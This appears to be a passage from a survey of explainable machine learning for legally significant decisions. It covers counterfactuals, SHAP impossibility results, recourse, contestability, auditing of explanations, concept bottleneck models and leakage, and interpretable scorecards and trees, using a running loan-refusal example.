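A strong counterfactual is the file closest to a refused applicant's that would have received the opposite decision. It shows that every closer file would also have been refused. A weak counterfactual is any file with the opposite decision, and it shows the outcome for that one file only. The heuristic searches used in practice can miss the closest file, so Günther and colleagues classify the counterfactuals these searches find as weak.

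A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed limit on how fast it can change. Suppose a lender guarantees that its score never changes by more than 3 points per 1,000 euros of income, and tells an applicant that she would have scored 66 with an income of 50,000 euros. If the threshold is 60, she can work out that 48,000 euros would also have been enough. Without knowing the score of 66, she could not tell how far below 50,000 euros her income could be and still be enough. The lender in the running example could not give such a guarantee for debt, because its score jumps by 10 points when the penalty starts to apply.

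Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more letters does not help. For anchors, the extension assumes that the anchors don't overlap.

### Attribution and the direction of change

An applicant who reads that her income lowered her score will probably assume that a higher income would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other attribution method with two properties. First, the inputs' contributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score of a reference group. Second, when the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's contribution depends only on that input's function.

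Two models that use only income might both give 20 points at 30,000 euros and 80 points at 40,000. In the first, the score rises steadily with income, while in the second it falls until 32,000 euros and then climbs steeply. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, measured against a reference applicant who earns 40,000, SHAP assigns −60 to income in both models. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether a small raise would improve the applicant's score.

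The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its behaviour further away to give the attribution any desired value. This requires some reference cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, such as neural networks. Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed effects than random guessing.

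Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, then raised and lowered one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. For almost every dataset, SHAP predicted whether raising the input would raise the output about as well as random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

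This result does not make SHAP's numbers wrong, because they compare the applicant with a reference and the experiment tested them on a different question. It matters for refusal letters because an applicant is likely to have that other question in mind. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing scores to groups of inputs instead.

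To find out whether an input matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by varying that input many times and checking whether the output changes. For a model with ten inputs and a known limit on how fast its output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time without any false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but an auditor with access to the model could carry out 20,000.

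### Recourse against robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, advice that works cannot always be similar for people with similar files, although those people would expect it to be. They treat advice as a direction in which to change one's file. It provides recourse if the person can reach a good enough result by moving in that direction, and it is robust if it never changes abruptly between neighbouring files.

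Suppose a lender approves requests for up to 10,000 euros, which people can repay from income, and for 20,000 euros or more, which it secures on property, but refuses everything in between. Applicants can't change their requests by more than 6,000 euros. Someone who asked for 11,000 euros can therefore succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asked for 19,000 only by asking for more. Somewhere between them the advice has to switch abruptly from "less" to "more", because a gradual change would pass through "change nothing", and an applicant who followed that advice would still be refused.

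The theorem assumes that people can change their files only by a limited amount and that their benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It proves that the conflict arises for some models, not for all. Linear models can avoid it, but some quadratic models have it. A lender can also avoid the conflict by giving several options, since advice that lists both "less" and "more" need not switch abruptly from one to the other. A sudden change in advice between two similar applicants therefore does not always mean that the method is bad.

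### How far the proofs bind real models

The results of Günther and colleagues depend on what the recipient knows, so they apply even when the lender's model is simple. If a lender uses a tree with three splits, the SHAP values are still uninformative to an applicant who has to allow for a tree of any depth. She can learn a great deal once she has a credible limit on the model's complexity.

The assumption that inputs vary continuously is less realistic. Lenders often sort inputs into bands, and many applicants have spent exactly two years in their jobs. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, provided every cell contains people. It becomes uninformative again if two inputs always move together, because SHAP also uses the model's scores for combinations of inputs that never occur, and those scores can take any value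 without affecting a real person.

Their framework also counts only what the applicant can exclude with certainty. An applicant who accepts probable conclusions might learn more, but their paper leaves that case to future research. *XAudit* (2022), which studies how explanations can help an auditor examine a model, shows how large the difference can be. Some of its worst-case results are pessimistic, but in its experiments every type of explanation considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed.

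The networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained are evidence for the opposite view, since nobody designed them to be difficult. Worst-case proofs seem to be a good reason for caution about explanations of neural networks, but a weak objection to explanations of scorecards with a few banded inputs. Large tree ensembles lie somewhere in between, and neither the proofs nor these experiments establish how informative explanations of a typical ensemble are.

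A lender could respond by publishing a limit on its model's complexity, but the limit has to be tight. For trees of depth 20, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on a sample of about a million people. A hundred trees of depth 3 added together can be as complicated as a single tree of depth 300, so promising "shallow trees" would do very little to limit the model's complexity.

### Explanation cards

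A lender can check how the model behaves around one applicant and tell her the result, instead of limiting the whole model. Günther and colleagues call this result an explanation card, and they built one for a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a corrected version of the German Credit data. The applicant had no savings, and the counterfactual advice was to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but changing her job or number of dependants might. The card also shows that similar applicants would get the same advice if they are younger than 26.5 and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

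Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could make the advice stop working. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with either a region around it in which the model approves everyone or a region around the applicant in which the same change works for everyone.

The lender would be less comfortable with a card for the running example. The applicant would score exactly 60 with eight years in the job, so the card would have to warn her that a 1,000-euro fall in income, or one more percentage point of debt, would reverse the approval unless she stayed in the job longer.

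Cards for SHAP are harder to write. Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease for a patient. It plots the SHAP values for age of the 50 patients most similar to that patient, and adds two lines that show how far the prediction itself could move if age changed. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as a guide to the effect of age. In one of their examples, the SHAP values rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls.

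A formula also indicates how far to trust such plots. If each input's SHAP value within the region depends almost entirely on that input, with leftover variance of at most *ε*, then a model that adds up one function per input can approximate the real model there with a mean squared error of at most *d*²*ε*, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, *d*² is 400, so the leftover variance must be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

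Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use cards to meet Article 13 of the AI Act, and deployers could use them as the basis for explanations under Article 86. That is plausible, since a card includes both an explanation and its limits. But they have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and the company being challenged would still write the card.

### Grounds for reversing a decision

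Even an informative explanation may not help an applicant who believes the lender made a mistake, because she needs evidence that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses of "wrong". A refusal may be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe in advance, or because her true data warrant a probability of repayment above the lender's own threshold.

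They prove that standard explanations establish neither, even when combined with sound common sense. Suppose the lender tells a rejected applicant that 100 euros more income would have been enough for approval. She objects that nearly identical people deserve the same answer. If she is right, either her rejection or the approval at the higher income is wrong, but it could be the approval. Suppose instead that LIME indicates that extra income lowers her chances. If its formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimated probabilities for applicants similar to her are wrong, but they may all fall on the correct side of the approval threshold.

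An applicant can use an anchor to compare the lender's reason with her own. Suppose the anchor correctly predicts refusal for 95% of nearby cases, and she believes that ten years without a missed payment should be enough for a loan. If her reason is sound, and more than 5% of nearby cases satisfy both her reason and the anchor's conditions, the lender wrongly refused at least one of those cases, though not necessarily hers. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such explanations reveal at most an error somewhere among the nearby cases, and most models make some errors.

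*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Huang and Grote, sets a lower standard for evidence, which need only show a possibility of error serious enough that the lender ought to review the case. An error close to the applicant might well meet that standard. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Freiesleben and colleagues are asking what evidence should reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote are asking what evidence should reopen it.

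Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside, but Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be sufficient grounds for a challenge, even if race was not the main reason for the decision or the smallest change that would have altered it. That particular counterfactual can be difficult to find. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same file. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing changes to combinations of characteristics, and for ten such characteristics with two values each, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

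Other errors are harder to detect this way. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that puts a man at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual about his diet helps only if he knows enough medicine to see why it is wrong. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals needlessly indirect for finding mistakes in the data, because the lender could show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

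Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that go further. The first is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could retrain its model many times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If 30 out of 100 equally justified models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, then a model picked at random has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because whichever answer is correct, at least 30 models give the other one. The disagreement is a good measure of how arbitrary a decision was. But this minimum chance of error can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal was more likely wrong than right.

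An applicant has a stronger case when the data are incorrect. If she can prove that she has spent eight years in her job, not the two on file, and the lender's own model approves the corrected file, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative values.

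The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it is given additional inputs. That supports taking new evidence seriously, but a lender has no model for weighing an unusual document. In practice, the two sides would have to negotiate.

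They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which could include presenting new evidence, and a right to an explanation could extend to trying out alternative values. This goes beyond what the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It would be expensive, because a lender would have to train many models that all meet its legal standards.

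Huang and Grote argue differently for a similar proposal. They want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them, which would stop the lender from selecting only harmless ones. The limit protects the model and other people's data, but a person with five queries may waste them. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. He knew he had bipolar disorder, but might not have realised that it affected his test results. They therefore suggest that case workers who know the model and earlier disputes advise people on what to ask. They accept that this is costly, and that better-off people may be quicker to use what they learn to game the system.

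### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants could also pool their letters and compare them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many letters the applicants would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold in a region around one person, as an anchor does. An outsider can check the rule against the decisions about other people in that region, so the region has to contain enough of them.

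If the smallest region contains a share *λ* of all applicants, the auditor needs on the order of 1/*λ* cases. In a pool of 10,000 letters, an anchor that covers one applicant in a thousand would typically cover about ten people, and one that covers one in a million would probably cover only the person who received it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing procedure with too few cases, there is a model and a set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a procedure that succeeds with enough cases.

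Regions can shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. In an artificial example with data on three nested spheres, every linear explanation for a person on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> share of people, where *d* is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that share is less than one in a billion. Real credit data may not look like this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors for tables with few inputs can be useful and checkable. Their analysis does not cover SHAP because SHAP does not come with a region. For complex models with many inputs, they conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can check the explanations.

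A lender that refuses to open its model could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The lender would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one model without disclosing it. With each letter it would send a proof that the committed model produced the score and that a stated procedure, with fixed settings, produced the explanation. Anyone could check the proof. This would prevent the lender from using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations, or from changing the reference group from letter to letter. But generating such proofs takes far more computing than running the model, and they guarantee only that the calculation was correct. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP would pass, because the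 detector would be part of the committed model and the explanation procedure would have run as stated.

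## Concept-based models: tests of whether the named concepts carry the decision

Feature attribution and counterfactuals describe a decision in terms of the model's inputs. This works for a loan model, because applicants understand income and debt, but an x-ray model's inputs are pixels, which nobody can meaningfully dispute one by one. Concept-based models use named properties instead, such as a bone spur in a knee. Researchers either look for these concepts in a trained network or build a model that must use them to reach its decision.

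### Looking for a concept in a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher can use concept activation vectors to test, for example, whether a network that grades arthritis responds to bone spurs.

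1. Collect a few dozen x-rays with bone spurs and a set of random x-rays, and record the activations each one produces in a chosen layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, on the side of the bone spurs, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each x-ray labelled "severe", calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "severe".

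In symbols, the sensitivity of class *k* to concept *C*, and the score for the whole class, are

$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:\ S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where *a(x)* is the list of activations for image *x*, *h<sub>k</sub>* the output for class *k* as a function of them, *v<sub>C</sub>* the concept vector and *X<sub>k</sub>* the set of images labelled *k*. If the step raises the output for 80 of 100 severe x-rays, the score is 0.8. A tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

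Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Later work found other problems. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of the vectors is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so a researcher can reduce this noise by collecting more. More examples don't settle which layer to use, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors from different layers of one network can give contradictory scores. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score also includes the contribution of any concepts correlated with it. A lender's network could therefore appear to respond to youth when it responds only to short job histories,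 which would mislead an auditor looking for age discrimination.

### Making the model decide through concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts inside the model. The first stage, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image, and the second stage, *f*, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Suppose the first stage rates joint space narrowing and bone spurs from 0 to 3, and the second calculates severity as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. For one knee, the first stage predicts 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so severity is 2.4. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its rating to 0. The second stage then recalculates severity as 1.2.

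Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. Independent training teaches the second stage from the concept values that experts marked. Sequential training teaches it from the first stage's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both stages together to minimise

$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and *λ* sets the balance between them. When *λ* is small, training can distort the concepts if that improves the answers.

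### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

In these early experiments, the bottleneck models lost little accuracy. On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts and severity grades from 0 to 3, they had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 18% for the standard network.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer and older designs and found that how much is lost depends heavily on the list of concepts. The "hard" models pass only a yes or no for each concept to the second stage, while the "soft" ones pass a probability or a longer list of numbers.

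| Images | Opaque network | Hard concepts | Soft concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73% | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 89% | 52–70% | 80–83% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 77% | 9–10% | 71–75% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 kinds of object. Alshami and colleagues calculate that even a predictor given the true yes-or-no value of every concept would be right about 12% of the time. The soft models were right more than 70% of the time, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than the concepts they name.

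### Leakage

Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's predicted value carries extra information about the answer, so that the stated reason is only part of the real one. Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant's employment is secure. It gives two applicants with permanent jobs 0.7 and 0.9, and a letter explaining the decision would describe both as "secure". If the gap reflects their neighbourhoods, the model's second stage, which makes the decision from the concept values, can treat the neighbourhoods differently, and neither letter would mention an address.

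Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage on the knee x-rays by training models with just one of the ten concepts. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models that predicted the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. Independently trained models had about the same error as the predictor given the true value, as expected without leakage.

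Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Their score for concept *i* is

$$L_i=\max\{0,\ r(\hat c_i)-r(c_i)\},\qquad r(c)=1-\frac{H(y\mid c)}{H(y)}$$

where *H(y)* is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone knows the concept, and *H(y | c)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The share that the concept removes is *r(c)*, and the score is the extra share that the predicted concept removes compared with the true one. If the uncertainty is 1 bit, the true concept removes 0.2 bits and the predicted one removes 0.35, the score is 0.15. A second score measures extra information that concepts carry about one another.

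Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage. On synthetic tabular data, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both predicted the concepts and the answer with about 99% accuracy. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model became as accurate as the concepts allowed, while the other fell to about 70%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across many models, the correlation between the score and this loss of accuracy was 0.84 on simple synthetic images but only 0.49 on real images of skin lesions, so the score is a less reliable warning on clinical data.

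A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.11 for the leakiest of four designs. One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. Alshami and colleagues argue that near-perfect concept predictions limited the leakage on PartImageNet. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that definition, the soft models leaked about 60 percentage points. The results may differ partly because the information-theoretic score measures each concept separately, while the second stage can combine small amounts of extra information from all 40.

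### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The simplest remedy for leakage is a hard model, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A soft model was still highly accurate, which only leakage can explain, while a hard model's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Alshami and colleagues also found almost no leakage in hard models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), however, suggests that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. Even yes-or-no concepts can encode extra information about the answer if training rewards it, so combining hard concepts with independent training is safer.

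Parisini and colleagues found that a larger *λ* reduces leakage in soft models but does not eliminate it. When they removed concepts that the task needed, leakage increased in 14 of 15 kinds of model. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so the model may encode that information in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several predictors on the true concepts. If none is accurate enough, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the developer needs more concepts or a different kind of model.

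*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without leakage is then too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes keeping the extra information in a separate part of the model, so that correcting a concept does not change that information, and training the model to answer well when every concept is set to its true value. On the bird photographs, with 22 concepts instead of the usual 112, a model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and responded better to corrections. For each species, about four of the five values it weighted most heavily matched those of the model without leakage.

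This argument is good for a birdwatcher's assistant but weaker for a lender's refusal letter, because 500 small influences can together outweigh the five largest, and the difference of 25 percentage points suggests that they matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, no concept model fully explains its predictions. But the law requires the lender to explain why it made its decision, and a model without leakage reports the only concepts its second stage used, even if it decides badly.

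### The right concept for the wrong reason

Stopping leakage does not guarantee that the first stage detects what its labels describe. A model could recognise a bird's species first and then predict the features that species usually has. Alshami and colleagues tested this with artificial images in which one feature of a bird had been swapped for another. The models detected the new feature in only 28% to 34% of cases, below chance, even though most of them predicted over 95% of concepts correctly on ordinary photographs.

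They also measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from the correct part of the image. For the bird models, the average was between 26% and 40% with one attribution method and between 53% and 68% with another. The exact figure therefore means little, although all three methods they tried gave lower figures for the two datasets of labelled parts.

A lender's model could make the same mistake by inferring insecure employment from an applicant's postcode. The second stage would receive only a yes or no, and the leakage score could be zero, yet the letter would give her job as the reason for a decision based on her address. To detect this, an auditor would have to change the postcode while keeping the employment record the same, and see whether the concept changed.

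### Corrections by real people

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a model trained with too small a *λ*, corrections slightly increased the error.

People have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 participants to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, or one sparrow species from another. The model classified 80% of the items correctly, and each participant received one of four levels of support.

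| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of AI support were not statistically significant overall. On emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

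Participants mostly changed the right concepts. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, and they were correct more often when they changed something (88%) than when they didn't (79%). With emails, changing concepts made no significant difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that corrections work best when concepts are easy to identify, such as a striped chest, and less well when they are open to interpretation, such as "time pressure" in an email. "Insecure employment" is more like "time pressure".

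About 35% of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than in the group that saw only the model's answer. The remaining participants may simply have been more motivated, although excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for emails.

### Concepts that other models name

Marking concepts by hand in thousands of training examples is expensive, so many developers ask a language model to propose concepts and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to judge which ones apply to each image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three such methods with expert labels on three datasets. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', even though experts had supplied the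 list of concepts, and the models often reached correct answers through poor concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in one automatically labelled model but no sign of it in its own design, which represents how concepts depend on one another.

A model's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are named correctly. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that, in bottlenecks attached to a finished network, concepts made from random numbers can be almost as accurate as meaningful ones. For example, suppose the network summarises an applicant in two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a developer arbitrarily defines "secure employment" as 2*a* + *b* and "heavy debt burden" as *a* − *b*. Adding the two gives 3*a*, so the second stage can recover *a*, then *b*, and decide exactly as the original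 network did, whatever the concepts are called.

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways more serious attempts go wrong. A developer may learn a concept from one collection of images and apply it to another where the concept looks different. Or the labelling model may make systematic errors, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. These errors become part of the learned concept, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

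Some developers use AI to check the names as well. *PriCBMs* (2026) had three vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, rate the quality of automatically generated concepts. Such ratings can show that a name fits the image, but not that the decision depended on it. Automatic tests can also contradict each other. Alshami and colleagues tested whether concepts that models had discovered without labels each had a single meaning. A measure based on written descriptions indicated that the concepts mixed several meanings, while one based on visual similarity indicated that most did not. They trust the visual measure because it agrees with earlier user studies. Researchers who look for concepts inside language models face the same problem of naming what they find.

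### From images to loan files

Most of these tests use photographs, while most duties to explain apply to decisions based on tables or text. The knee x-rays and skin lesions are clinical data, but they are also images. The table that Parisini and colleagues used is synthetic, and the emails come closest to an ordinary office decision. None of these experiments involved a lender's or an employer's model.

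Radiologists can usually settle whether a knee has a bone spur, but whether a two-year job counts as "secure employment" depends on how the lender defines the term. If the definition is a simple rule about recorded data, such as three years with one employer, the lender can apply it directly without a neural network. Concept bottlenecks therefore seem more useful for unstructured material, such as CVs, medical images or descriptions of bank transactions.

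A concept bottleneck gives the staff who oversee a system under Article 14 of the AI Act a more precise way to intervene than overriding the final score. A recruiter could correct "no management experience" and see whether the candidate's ranking changes. The provider's technical documentation could list each concept's definition, label source, error rate and leakage, along with the model's accuracy after corrections.

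Explaining the decision in a letter to an applicant is harder. "Your employment was rated insecure" gives her something to dispute, but it explains only the second stage, from concepts to decision. The first stage, which produces the rating from her data, is usually an opaque network. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the lender must also explain which of her data it used and how, so the letter would need to add the records behind the rating.

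| Legal test | Concept activation vectors | Bottleneck with hard concepts | Bottleneck with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Uncertain, since scores vary with layer and examples | Yes from concepts to decision, not from data to concepts | Only in part, because of leakage |
| Specific to the case | No, the usual score describes a class | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | If the name fits | If the name fits | If the name fits, though the numbers may mislead |
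| Usable for a challenge | Hardly | Yes, if the lender defines the concept and shows the records behind it | Less so, because a valid correction may have the wrong effect |
| Checkable by others | With access to the network and examples | With access to the model and independently labelled cases | The same, plus leakage tests |

For decisions with legal effects, hard concepts with independent training are the better choice, even if they make the model somewhat less accurate. If accuracy drops a lot, the lender's list of concepts probably leaves out something that matters to repayment, and the lender should find out what that is before sending any letters.

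## Models interpretable by design: comparisons of accuracy and readability

A concept bottleneck model is readable only from its concepts onwards, because an opaque network usually produces them. A model interpretable by design has no opaque stage, so a person can follow the whole path from the recorded data to the decision. Experts used to write such models by hand. Newer programs search for the most accurate model within strict limits on its form.

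### How programs fit scorecards, trees and additive models

A scorecard adds up whole-number points. A lender could produce one by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs, and then rounding the weights. But rounding can lose a lot. If five inputs each have a weight of 0.4, all five round to zero, although together they were worth 2. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called RiskSLIM that searches for whole-number points directly. In slightly adapted notation, it minimises

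$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{ij}}\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_j 1_{[b_j\neq 0]},\qquad b_j\in\{-10,\dots,10\}$$

Here *b<sub>j</sub>* is the number of points for input *j*, *x<sub>ij</sub>* is that input's value in past case *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term is larger when the points fit past outcomes badly, and the second adds *λ* for every input used. One RiskSLIM scorecard predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It gives one point for each of four facts, such as being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A score of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73%, and 3 means 88%.

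A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each end point, or leaf, gives a decision. Most programs build trees greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never go back. Finding the best possible tree is much harder. According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every dataset. Programs for optimal trees manage on many real datasets by ruling out large groups of trees at once. They minimise

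$$\text{share of past cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}$$

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. A tree with five leaves and a 20% error rate scores 0.25, so it beats a tree with eight leaves and an 18% error rate, which scores 0.26.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, review this family. With pairwise terms, its form is

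$$g\bigl(E[y\mid x]\bigr)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each *f<sub>i</sub>* can be plotted as a curve, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* as a surface that shows the joint effect of two inputs. *P* is a short list of input pairs. For yes-or-no outcomes, *g* usually converts the probability into log-odds, so that the sum can take any value.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is the version that appears most often in recent comparisons. It builds its curves from many small trees.

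1. Start with flat curves. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors using one input only, and add a fraction of the result to that input's curve.
2. Move on to the next input, and cycle through all of them many times.
3. Test which pairs of inputs would remove most of the error that is left, and fit a surface for each of the best pairs.

The lender's formula in the running example has this form. The terms for income, debt and years in the job are straight lines, and the 10-point penalty is a pairwise term.

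### The reasons for one refusal

The lender can explain the refusal by sending the applicant her filled-in points table, without using SHAP or LIME. The penalty has its own line in the table, so nobody has to divide it between two inputs. If the lender used a decision tree, she would read a single path, such as "income below 40,000 euros, less than three years in the job: refused". The lender refuses everyone on that path, so it works like an anchor with perfect precision, and she can safely apply it to other people.

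A letter that gives only two reasons still needs a reference point for comparison, because the points alone don't show which of them are unusually low. The same model can also sometimes be written with different lists of terms. Suppose the lender rewrites its penalty as two rules: subtract 10 points for debt over 35%, and give them back to anyone who has also spent at least three years in the job. Every applicant's score stays the same, but the letter now lists high debt as a fault in itself. Zhang and colleagues explain that this problem arises because only the sum of the terms can be learned from the data. Software can resolve it with a convention, for instance that each pairwise term must average zero over either of its inputs. The lender should state which convention it uses.

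Images, unlike tables, have no columns whose contributions a model can add up. Rudin describes prototype networks, which learn typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how closely each part of a new photograph resembles these prototypes, then adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they derive from. The final sum is an exact explanation, but the similarities come from an opaque calculation. A viewer can learn that the throat resembles a sparrow's throat, but not whether the resemblance lies in colour, shape or lighting.

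### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong for one in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

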